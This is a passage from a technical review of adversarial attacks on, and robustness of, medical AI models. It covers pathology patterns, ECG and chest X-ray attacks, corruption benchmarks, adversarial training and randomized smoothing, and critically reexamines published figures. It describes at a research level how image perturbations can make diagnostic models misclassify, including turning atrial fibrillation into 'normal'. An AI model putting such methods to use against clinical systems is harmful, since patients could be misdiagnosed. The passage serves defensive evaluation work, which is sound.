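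Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the pattern transfers. It contains dark specks that resemble cell nuclei, which all pathology models learn to detect. It also has a faint grid that matches the squares into which these networks divide an image. The second reason applies less to convolutional networks, which don't divide images this way, but the pattern also impaired two of them.

The effect on whole slides was much smaller. A pathologist's slide is far larger than the test images, so software cuts it into many pieces and combines their features. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides, and its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. They made a new pattern for this attack using SlideChat's own image encoder, CONCH, so the attack was not transferred from another model. The original pattern had reduced the accuracy of a classifier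 built on CONCH from 95.6% to 78.9%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that combining the pieces does not reduce the damage. Their figures support this only in part. SlideChat's accuracy fell by an average of 5 points, far less than the 85 points that UNI2-h lost, although SlideChat had less accuracy to lose because it was right on barely half the questions before the attack. Some of its falls were larger than the average. Accuracy in judging whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps decide on hormone treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

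The team cut up the slide before adding the pattern to each piece. An intruder who altered a stored slide would need to know where the software cuts it, or have a pattern that works wherever the cuts fall.

### Attacks on heart traces

Ordinary PGD works badly on an electrocardiogram (ECG) because it leaves small square steps that no heart produces. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) smoothed the change they added to the signal by replacing each point of it with a weighted average of its neighbours, and searched for the change that would do the most harm after smoothing. They attacked a network that had won a 2017 competition to classify heart rhythms from a single pair of electrodes.

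The smooth attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the traces that the network had originally classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the attack's target was a diagnosis of "normal". Two specialists compared 250 altered traces with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs showed the same class of rhythm. When they had to pick the altered trace in a pair, they were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% of the time for the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

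The team made 1,000 variations of one harmful trace by adding a little noise and smoothing it again. The network misclassified all 1,000, so the harmful traces were not rare accidents.

A universal attack, which uses a single pattern for every input, is harder on ECGs than on slides. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) found that such a pattern fails if it is small enough to go unnoticed, such as one limited to 10 microvolts, because heart traces vary so much from person to person. But an attacker may not need to alter a digital file. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) describes a device, built from off-the-shelf hardware, that made an arrhythmia classifier err by interfering with the physical signal. The classifier was a simple one that the researchers had set up themselves.

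### Small changes and plausible changes

A pixel budget, which limits how much an attack may change each pixel, is a poor measure of whether an altered case could pass as a real one. If a patient stands slightly to the left during an X-ray, thousands of pixels change by far more than any usual budget allows, but the diagnosis stays the same. Faint noise can stay within the budget and still look unlike anything an X-ray machine produces.

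In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked chest X-ray models without limiting how much the pixels could change. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in response to a text prompt. Their software partly obscures a real X-ray with noise, and the diffusion model rebuilds it using the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an invented word. The attack uses the classifier's gradient to adjust how the software interprets the prompt until the classifier misdiagnoses the rebuilt X-ray.

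For one model that detects atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.39 under attack. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% in a test with many diseases. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed what the X-ray shows, in which case a changed prediction might not be a mistake. Pal and colleagues call the clinician's review a first assessment and want several radiologists to repeat it.

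Another approach is to make small changes only to the diseased area of the image, as *LatAtk* does (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). This should make the attack harder for software to detect, but doctors look most closely at the diseased area.

Pixel budgets don't suit most health records, because a diagnosis code is either present or absent and can't be changed by a small amount. *SurvAttack* (2024) attacks models that predict how long patients will survive, without access to the models' parameters. For each code in a record, it scores how much editing it would change the prediction and how well the edited record would keep its clinical meaning. It draws replacement codes from medical ontologies (structured lists of related terms) and checks how often codes occur together in real patients.

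Rules about single values are easier to apply but cruder. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) keeps each altered answer within a normal-looking range. For example, systolic blood pressure may not exceed 140 in patients under 60, 150 in those aged 60 to 79, or 160 in older patients. These limits exclude the many real patients with higher readings. They also allow a change from 110 to 139, which might be a real difference in the patient's health. When an edit to a record changes the diagnosis, it is often unclear whether the model was fooled or the edited record describes a patient whose health is different.

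### Reporting an attack so that others can compare it

Bortsova and colleagues summarise rules that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. Under these rules, researchers should state a precise threat model, use several kinds of attack, adapt the attacks to any defence, and report every setting. They should also run sanity checks, such as confirming that a many-step attack in a white-box test does at least as much damage as a one-step attack. Bortsova and colleagues add that researchers should choose the budget separately for each type of image and explain how they judged whether the changes were visible.

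Interpreting an attack's budget requires knowing both its norm and its pixel scale. A budget of 0.02 means 5.1 brightness levels out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, but about 2.6 if they run from −1 to 1. The table converts the budgets of the main image studies.

| Study | Budget as reported | Largest change, in levels out of 255 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues, PGD | L∞, 0.02, no pixel scale given | 2.6 or 5.1 on the usual scales | 20 |
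| Bortsova and colleagues | L∞, 0.02 on −1 to 1 | 2.6 | 1 (FGSM) or 20 (PGD) |
| Minagi and colleagues, skin and X-ray | L2, 4% of an average image's norm | No fixed limit per pixel | One pass through 100,000 photographs |
| Wang and colleagues | L∞, 20 on 0 to 255 | 20 | 1,800, for one shared pattern |
| Pal and colleagues, FGSM and PGD | Not given | Unknown | Not given |

Wang and colleagues used a budget nearly eight times that of Bortsova and colleagues, who could already see a faint change in X-rays at 2.6 levels. Wang and colleagues call their altered images almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they describe no blinded test with pathologists, and they report clear visual changes in one outside collection.

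Weak attack settings can make a model look robust. When Wang and colleagues attacked UNI2-h, its accuracy was 67.2% with FGSM but 12.27% with the universal pattern. The comparison by Pal and colleagues has a similar problem. FGSM did more damage than PGD in three of their six tests, and PGD lowered the AUROC of one atelectasis model only from 0.756 to 0.745. Finlayson and colleagues had already used PGD to lower the AUROC of three models to 0.000, so Pal and colleagues' PGD attack was probably badly tuned. It is therefore uncertain whether the diffusion attack is really stronger.

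Researchers should also report the number of restarts, which are repeated runs of PGD from different random points within the budget. An attack usually counts as successful if any run succeeds. If each run had an independent 30% chance of success on an image, at least one of five runs would succeed 83% of the time. Real runs are less independent, but the number of restarts still affects the measured success rate.

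AutoAttack is a standard package that avoids much of this tuning. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* lists AutoAttack's four attacks as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, in case one loss gives no useful gradient. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Square changes random square regions of the input and keeps the changes that help the attack. It doesn't use gradients, so it can expose a model that resists the other attacks only because its gradients are misleading.

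Success rates can also have different denominators. Han and colleagues' 74% covers only traces that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's accuracy was 88%, so the attack succeeded on about 65% of all traces. Minagi and colleagues count every image whose diagnosis changes, whether or not it was right before. On their chest X-rays, the pattern made the model call nearly everything normal. Half the X-rays were already normal, so the rate could not rise much above 50%, however strong the attack. When an attack aims for a chosen diagnosis, its success rate can include images that the model already gave that diagnosis. Minagi and colleagues' skin model classified about 65% of unaltered photographs as ordinary moles, so an attack aiming for that diagnosis would appear to succeed about 65% of the time even if it changed nothing.

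## Testing against ordinary noise and changes of equipment

An adversarial attack searches for the most harmful change to an input within a set limit. Most disturbances to hospital data are accidental, so testers have to simulate each kind and measure how much it worsens the model's performance.

### What goes wrong with real data

Patients move during scans, which blurs the image or leaves ghost copies of an organ's edge. Archives compress images to save space, and heavy JPEG compression leaves faint square blocks. Pathology laboratories use different amounts of dye, so the same tumour can look purple in one hospital and pink in another. Scanners also differ in sharpness, contrast and processing software. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) examined 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners. Performance fell in 11 of them, and the size of the drop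 depended on the type of scan.

On an electrocardiogram (ECG), breathing makes the baseline drift, tense muscles add fine jitter, mains wiring adds a steady oscillation, and a loose electrode can produce spikes that look like heartbeats. Adding independent random noise to each point imitates only the jitter. Health records instead have gaps and wrong timestamps, which don't behave like noise.

### How a corruption benchmark works

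A corruption benchmark is a set of test cases that software has damaged in known ways. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) builds one from 12 public image collections covering nine types of imaging. The corruptions are chosen to suit each collection, such as air bubbles and stain deposits for tissue slides, or the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves for skin photographs. Each corruption comes in five strengths.

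The benchmark computes two scores from the balanced error, and lower is better for both. The balanced error is 100% minus the average of the accuracies for each class, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. For each disturbance, the first score is the sum of a model's errors at the five strengths divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an old network used as the baseline. If a model's errors are 22%, 24%, 26%, 30% and 38%, which add up to 140, and AlexNet's add up to 200, the model scores 70%. The second, relative score first subtracts each network's error on clean images from each of its five errors. If both networks have a clean error of 20%, the totals become 40 and 100, and the relative score is 40%.

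The table gives averages over all 12 collections.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean (%) | Balanced accuracy, corrupted (%) | Relative score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 166 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 148 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 114 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 78.9 | 72.0 | 60 |

DenseNet121 performed slightly better than the vision transformer on clean images but more than 12 percentage points worse on damaged ones, so a developer who tested only on clean images would probably choose the less robust model. *Learning Robust Representations for Medical Diagnosis* (Paschali, 2021) also reports that models with similar performance on clean data differed substantially under adversarial attack.

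One remedy is to train on damaged images. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a smaller network on the same kinds of damage used in the test, its average AUROC on the corrupted images rose from 0.841 to 0.933, a gain of 0.092. When they held back each category of damage from training and tested on that category, the gain shrank to 0.040. RandAugment, a general method not designed for medical images, gained 0.039. Most of the original gain therefore depended on knowing the kinds of damage in advance, and a hospital can't list every fault its next scanner will have.

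### Results for newer models

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and models that outline structures in them. Their benchmark has 40 disturbances, 28 of them specific to one type of imaging, such as metal streaks in CT. The image collection used in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) has seven disturbances, all general ones such as blur and pixelation.

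The worst results came from drawing a box around a named structure. MedGemma, Google's medical model, got 65.4% of the boxes right on clean images and 22.3% on damaged ones. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small addition to the model and leaves the rest unchanged. In outlining tasks, LoRA lost about twice as much overlap with the correct outline as full fine-tuning (0.048 against 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1). But they didn't try full fine-tuning on the box task, so the task itself may be sensitive to image damage.

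They also conclude that disturbances specific to medical imaging are disproportionately harmful in outlining. But in their own results with full fine-tuning, these disturbances did more damage than the general ones on three of the five datasets and less on the other two.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models from 2025 or earlier on 24,894 questions. Three radiologists set the severity of the degradation so that the milder level kept diagnostic features intact and the harsher level made diagnosis difficult but still possible. Average accuracy fell by only 3.0 percentage points, to 36.6%. GPT-5, the best model, fell by 3.5 points to 64.5%.

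The two benchmarks gave very different results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost 2.9 points in the test by Liu and colleagues and 36.1 points in the question-answering test by Cui and colleagues. Cui and colleagues set severity with a formula for how similar two images look, which doesn't guarantee that a radiologist could still read the most degraded images. Image severity can't fully explain Gemini's larger loss, because the other models lost less than 8 points on the same images. A hospital shouldn't quote a robustness figure without knowing who chose how degraded the test images would be.

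Liu and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how consistent the answers were. On damaged images, the models' accuracy fell, but their answers stayed about as consistent as on clean ones. Consistency is an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model can repeat the same guess. Still, the result suggests that a hospital can't rely on repeating questions to detect images that are too poor to use.

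### Why surviving noise says little about attacks

In the weighted-sum model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker's changes add up, while random changes mostly cancel. In a simple case where each of the d inputs has a weight of w or −w and moves up or down by ε, the attack moves the total by d × w × ε.

If the directions are random, each input contributes +wε or −wε with equal probability, so its contribution has mean zero and variance (wε)². The contributions are independent, so their variances add up to d × (wε)², and the typical shift is the square root, √d × w × ε. The attack therefore moves the total √d times as far as random changes of the same size. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

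The advantage is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is at most √d, when all the weights are equal in size, and smaller when they are unequal. If only 1% of the inputs had any weight, and those weights were equal, the advantage would be about 39.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved a closely related result for linear models. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to networks whose decision boundary, the surface between two answers, is nearly flat close to the image. They also showed that an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen directions out of d needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. On four networks, the measured sizes averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The random-noise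 control of Wang and colleagues is also consistent with these results, since it hardly affected a pathology model that their attack had reduced to guessing.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial vulnerability and errors on randomly noisy images are closely related. If a linear model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of only 0.23 from the original, while the noisy copies of a 32-pixel-square colour image are typically 5.5 away. Ford and colleagues found that real networks fairly closely followed the linear model's relationship between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error.

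Failure in noise is therefore good evidence that an attack would work, but success in noise is much weaker evidence that an attack would fail. By the same formula, cutting the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to one in a million increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48. Confirming an error rate that low would take millions of noisy test images, but an attacker would need a change only about twice as large.

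### The claim that routine artefacts act like attacks

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) audited a DenseNet121 that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They fine-tuned it on 600 images and tested it on 150. A one-step gradient attack with ε = 0.021 cut its accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%.

They describe this budget as 2.1% of the brightness range and argue that scanner calibration, JPEG compression and network transmission cause changes of comparable size, so clinical models may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone. They cite a paper on network intrusion detection and a survey of adversarial robustness in medical imaging for the size of these artefacts, but did not test any artefacts or random noise themselves.

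Even if the sizes match, the conclusion doesn't follow. For the equal-weight linear model, random changes would have to be 388 times as large as the attack to move the score as far. That is about eight times the brightness range, which is impossible in any image. A real network isn't linear, so the figure is only a guide, but the gap is too large to ignore.

Routine artefacts aren't random either, and some affect a model much more than noise does. Suppose 60% of the linear model's weights are positive and 40% are negative. A scanner that brightens every pixel by ε moves the total a fifth as far as the worst attack does, and about 78 times as far as typical random changes do. If the weights were split evenly, the same brightening would have no effect. All of these changes are the same size per pixel, so a hospital can't tell from their size which will alter a diagnosis.

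Ford and colleagues found that one network was 57% accurate on everyday photographs with severe random noise, but only 10% accurate on the published copies of such images, which had also been through JPEG compression. People could hardly see the difference. So the concern raised in the audit may be right for some models, and DenseNet121 did badly on MedMNIST-C.

One result in the audit may also show this, though Gabriel and Yusuf interpret it differently. When they blurred the attacked X-rays as a defence, accuracy fell further, to 34.7%, about the same as guessing among three diagnoses. The blur itself may have caused much of the loss, but they didn't report testing blurred images without the attack. That test would have revealed more about the effect of ordinary image quality than the attack did. Properly checking their claim would mean running the same X-rays through real compression and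 a second scanner, then adding random changes of 0.021 as a control.

### Does adversarial training help in a new hospital?

Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked images, might still protect against ordinary variation by stopping the model from relying on fragile details. Two studies tested this on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. Both trained models on images from some of the hospitals and tested them on images from a hospital not used in training.

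*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary pixel attacks limited to 2 brightness levels out of 255. Accuracy under attack at the new hospital rose from about 0% to 61%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly. On four collections of non-medical images, accuracy in the unseen setting fell by 5 to 17 percentage points.

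Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseAT*, got a better result from a different kind of attack. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their attack shifts only the phases, which disturbs the arrangement of the tissue more than its overall texture. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images from unseen hospitals. Sharshar and colleagues' figures are averages over the five hospitals, each held out in turn.

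| Study | Starting network | Ordinary training (%) | Random phase shifts (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhamoud and colleagues | Pre-trained | 93.6 | Not tested | 91.4 |
| Sharshar and colleagues | Untrained | 77.9 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| Sharshar and colleagues | Pre-trained | 90.7 | Not reported | 91.7 |

About half of the 7.8-point gain came from random phase shifts, which need no attack. Pre-training on everyday photographs raised accuracy by more than the whole method did. With pre-training, the method added only one point, and at one of the five hospitals it lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 86.9%. Without pre-training, as in the 7.8-point result, the method also raised average accuracy on unseen collections of retinal photographs from 51.8% to 58.1%.

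Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network better at handling noise and blur in everyday photographs but worse at handling fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast changes, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. This makes the method a poor fit for X-rays, whose contrast varies from machine to machine. Adversarial training doesn't seem to be a general solution for new equipment, and a hospital should probably first try a pre-trained network and random changes to the training images, which take little compute.

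### Missing values carry information

Gaps in a health record usually have a cause. Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate. Doctors measure blood lactate, which rises in severe infection, in the 200 patients who look ill, including 40 of the 50 who will deteriorate. The risk of deterioration is then 20% for patients with a lactate result and 1.25% for those without one, a 16-fold difference based only on whether the test was done.

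Values are "missing completely at random" when the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient. Gaps caused by a broken analyser come close to this, but gaps left because a doctor decided not to order a test don't. Doctors tend to order lactate tests for sicker patients, so if developers fill the gaps with the average of the measured values, they give healthier patients a lactate value typical of sicker ones. Adding an input that records whether the test took place avoids this, but the model then depends on the doctors' testing habits.

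Deleting values at random is therefore a poor robustness test. If testers erase half of the lactate results, 100 patients with a 20% risk will look like patients with a 1.25% risk, but the ward's doctors would rarely cause this mistake. The test would also miss a more likely problem, which is that the hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone on arrival. The risk among patients with a result would then fall from 20% to 5%, and the model may raise far too many alarms even though every value is correct. A better test would remove all the results from one analyser for a few hours, or copy another hospital's testing habits.

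Late data entry causes a similar problem. A nurse may take a patient's blood pressure at noon but enter it at four o'clock, recording the time as noon. A model tested on old records would have that reading when predicting at one o'clock, but on a live ward it wouldn't. Developers can check for this if the system stores both the measurement time and the entry time. If it stores only one, they may not discover the problem until a silent trial, when the model has only the data staff have entered so far.

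## Training and certifying models to resist small changes

Developers can make a model more resistant to small changes by attacking it throughout training and correcting its mistakes. This usually works against the kind of attack they used, but it doesn't guarantee resistance to other kinds. They can also build a model that is mathematically guaranteed to resist every change up to a certain size, though so far that size has been tiny. Both methods usually make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary patients.

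### Attacking a model while training it

Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over the training data. Adversarial training replaces each loss with the worst one an attacker could cause within the budget ε:

minimise over θ: the average of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ whose largest single change is at most ε]

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as the two halves of this min-max problem. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. FGSM approximates the inner maximum in one step, and PGD searches for it more thoroughly.

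The developer takes a small batch of images and runs PGD on each one against the current model. The developer then computes the parameter gradient on the attacked images, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. Each batch needs new attacks because the model's weak points change as its parameters are updated. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) first retrained on images they had attacked in advance, and robustness did not improve.

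Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much. Developers can reduce this by attacking only part of the data. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) used five steps on every other batch in *SafeMed-R1*, which should multiply the computation by about 3.5. Their training schedule grew by only a third, from 144 to 192 hours for each type of medical image, perhaps because much of the time was spent generating text.

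### Results on tissue slides

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet, which is a common convolutional network, and a vision transformer to distinguish the three main subtypes of kidney cancer. They trained both networks on slides from 897 patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients from Aachen. For each slide, they averaged the network's predictions for 100 random tiles to get the result.

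The table gives the AUROC under PGD attacks with three budgets. The ResNet's adversarial training used the largest of them.

| Network and training | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Transformer, adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

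Adversarial training seems to have worked very well for the ResNet, lowering its AUROC on ordinary slides by only 0.006 and preserving nearly all the rest under attack. It worked less well on a harder task, telling apart two subtypes of stomach cancer. There, the strongest attack reduced the ordinary ResNet's AUROC from 0.782 to 0.000. Adversarial training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.595, which is not much better than guessing, and lowered the AUROC without an attack to 0.754.

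The protection also depended on the attack resembling the one used in training. AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise, succeeded at its largest setting on 55.8% of kidney tiles against the ordinary ResNet and 75.8% against the adversarially trained one. PGD with a budget of 0.1, far above the one used in training, also succeeded more often against the adversarially trained network (72.4%) than against the ordinary one (64.0%). Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training requires knowing the attack precisely in advance.

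### Are vision transformers inherently robust?

Without special training, the transformer resisted the small attacks far better than the ResNet did. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that transformers are inherently robust and that pathology should rely on them.

A convolutional network that was larger than the ResNet and pre-trained on more images was about as vulnerable to PGD, so size and pre-training probably don't explain why the transformer was more robust. The Square attack, which uses no gradients, was also much less successful against the transformer, so the transformer's robustness wasn't merely due to misleading gradients.

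But the advantage disappears when the budget is large, in their own results. The table gives the percentage of 450 tiles on which each attack changed an ordinarily trained network's prediction.

| Attack | ResNet, ε = 0.0015 | Transformer, ε = 0.0015 | ResNet, ε = 0.1 | Transformer, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.0 | 12.9 | 64.2 | 55.1 |
| PGD | 50.2 | 14.4 | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| Square | 24.0 | 3.1 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
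| FAB | 44.4 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| AutoAttack | 48.7 | 13.3 | 54.9 | 55.8 |

The paper's claim that transformers are "orders of magnitude" more robust is too strong even at the small budgets, because no attack in these results was ten times as successful against a convolutional network as against a transformer.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues discount the results at 0.1, arguing that people can start to see changes of that size. Their own test put the threshold higher, at 0.13 for attacks on the transformer and 0.19 for attacks on the ResNet, though it consisted of one doctor looking at three tiles. The suspiciously low success rates at 0.1 are a better reason for caution. A budget 67 times as large should let a well-tuned attack succeed almost every time, so both networks are probably weaker than they appear in the table. The results at 0.1 show that the transformer is unsafe, but not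 which network is safer.

The paper doesn't state its pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0015 is 0.38 of a grey level out of 255, and if they run from −1 to 1, it is 0.19. Both are less than half a level, and ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the attacked slide would round every value back to the original and erase the attack. An intruder in a hospital's archive therefore couldn't use it. The attacker would have to change the numbers inside the software after it had loaded the slide, which requires even more access.

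The smallest change a file can store is one level, which is at least 2.6 times the largest of the small budgets. The main results skip from those budgets to 0.1, which is 13 or 26 levels, so they provide little evidence about the range where a realistic attack would probably fall.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues made a universal pattern with a budget of 20 levels, or 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 52 times the 0.0015 budget, but close to the 0.1 budget at which the earlier transformer failed. The pattern reduced a transformer-based pathology model's accuracy to chance. It also cut the accuracy of two convolutional models on one collection of tissue images, from 92.75% to 46.89% and from 83.14% to 20.01%. Because the pattern was designed against a transformer, the results can't be used to rank the two designs either.

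The 2022 and 2026 results are compatible. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer's gradients were consistently smaller than the ResNet's. For tiny changes, the loss rises by the size of the change (ε) times the sum of the gradients' absolute values, so a network with gradients a third as large needs a change three times as large for the same rise in loss. Such a network would look robust when the changes are small and fail when they are large. A transformer may therefore be a sensible choice for a pathology model, but a hospital shouldn't count it as a defence. Under the strongest small attack, the adversarially trained ResNet did better than either transformer.

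### Newer tests on CT and on models that answer questions

Balli and colleagues found that adversarial training did not measurably reduce their model's accuracy. The model uses CT scans of a plastic test object, or phantom, to determine whether a faint cylinder is visible and where it is. Hospitals could use such a model to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image. Half of the training loss came from ordinary images and half from images altered by an attack.

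The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, instead of working within a fixed budget. Training reduced the attack's success rate on the visibility judgement from 52% to 7%, with no significant change in the model's agreement with human observers. The trained model was almost immune to FGSM up to a budget of about 0.01, but FGSM's success rate still peaked near 60% at a budget of around 0.1.

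The 52% is a weak baseline, because an attack with no size limit should nearly always succeed against an undefended model. Balli and colleagues note that success rates against leading networks approach 100%. Their attack may have struggled because they had to convert the model's single score into four artificial classes to run it. They also didn't test PGD. A phantom has no unusual anatomy or rare diseases, so this is the kind of task where one would least expect robustness to reduce accuracy.

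Pramana and colleagues used 88,995 pairs of questions and real medical images from eight types of imaging. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small public model that reads images and text, to answer the questions. One version gives only an answer, while another writes out its reasoning first and had an extra stage of training that rewarded good reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
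|---|---|---|
| Public model, no medical training | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Answer only, ordinary training | 95.4 | 26.1 |
| Answer only, adversarial training | 92.8 | 82.3 |
| With reasoning, ordinary training | 94.3 | 25.1 |
| With reasoning, adversarial training | 91.5 | 84.5 |

Ordinary medical training made the model much more accurate than the public model it came from, but also much easier to attack. Adversarial training removed most of that weakness and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

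Adversarial training lowers the answer-only model's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.66 percentage points and raises it on attacked images by 56.20. It therefore reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than 4.5% of images, far more than a hospital should expect among its own scans.

Pramana and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning makes a model more robust, but the 2.2-point difference under attack could equally come from the extra stage of adversarial training. Nobody has yet attacked the reasoning itself. The paper describes only a PGD attack on this model and doesn't give the budget used in the test. The training budget of 0.01 applied to numbers the network computes from its input, not to pixels, so it can't be converted into grey levels.

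*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025), a paper on skin lesions, reports much larger drawbacks, with a 12% loss of clean accuracy and 1.8 times the training time for a 58% reduction in successful attacks. However, these figures deserve little weight because they refer to evasion attacks, while the methods section describes only a data-poisoning tool.

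### Combining several networks

An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and combines their answers, in the hope that an attack that fools one will not fool the others. Suppose an attack fools each of three networks on 30% of images. If the failures are independent, it fools at least two of them, and so makes the majority vote wrong, on 21.6% of images. If all three networks fail on the same images, the ensemble is no better than one network. If a stronger attack fools each network on 60% of images, independent failures make the majority vote wrong on 64.8%, which is worse than using a single network.

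Independence between an ensemble's models is also hard to achieve. Wiedeman and Wang attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to networks learning the same patterns when trained on the same task, which is also a reason to expect them to fail together. An attacker with white-box access can also run PGD on the average loss of the whole ensemble. In medical imaging, Almalik and colleagues combine several predictions from one vision transformer. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, list this method among defences that come without a guarantee.

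### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing also takes a vote, but among noisy copies of the image instead of among networks. The software adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and runs the network on the result. It does this many times and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a share p of the votes, no change to the original image with an L2 norm below R can alter the outcome, where

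R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28.

The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced the same vote. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance r in some direction, the noisy copies shift with it, and some that the network classified correctly may now be misclassified. All that is known about the network is that its right answers cover a region containing a share p of the original copies. The worst network is the one whose region would lose the most votes after the shift.

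Moving the cloud of copies makes points ahead of it more likely and points behind it less likely, by a factor that depends only on how far along the attacker's direction a point lies. The worst region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, because those points lose the most probability. For the region to hold a share p of the original copies, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the image. After a shift of r, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead, and the share of right answers is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The right answer keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

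With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, R is 0.32. A shift of 0.20 could reduce the vote from 90% to 68% at worst, and a shift of 0.32 could reduce it to 50%.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a more general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the winner's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. If every other vote is assumed to go to a single rival, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to the simpler version. The paper also proves that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For a linear model, the same formula gives the distance to the nearest error, which Ford and colleagues calculated from the error rate in noise.

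Nobody can compute p exactly, so the software estimates it. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The software uses a few noisy copies to identify the likely winner, then a separate, larger set to calculate a cautious lower limit for the winner's share. If that limit is not above one half, the software abstains.

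Using the lower limit for p restricts the radius. If all 100 copies agree and the developer accepts a 0.1% risk of a false guarantee, the lower limit for p is 93.3%, and R cannot exceed 1.5σ. With 10,000 copies in full agreement, the lower limit is 99.93% and R is 3.2σ, so a hundred times as much computation roughly doubles the radius.

### How little the certificates cover

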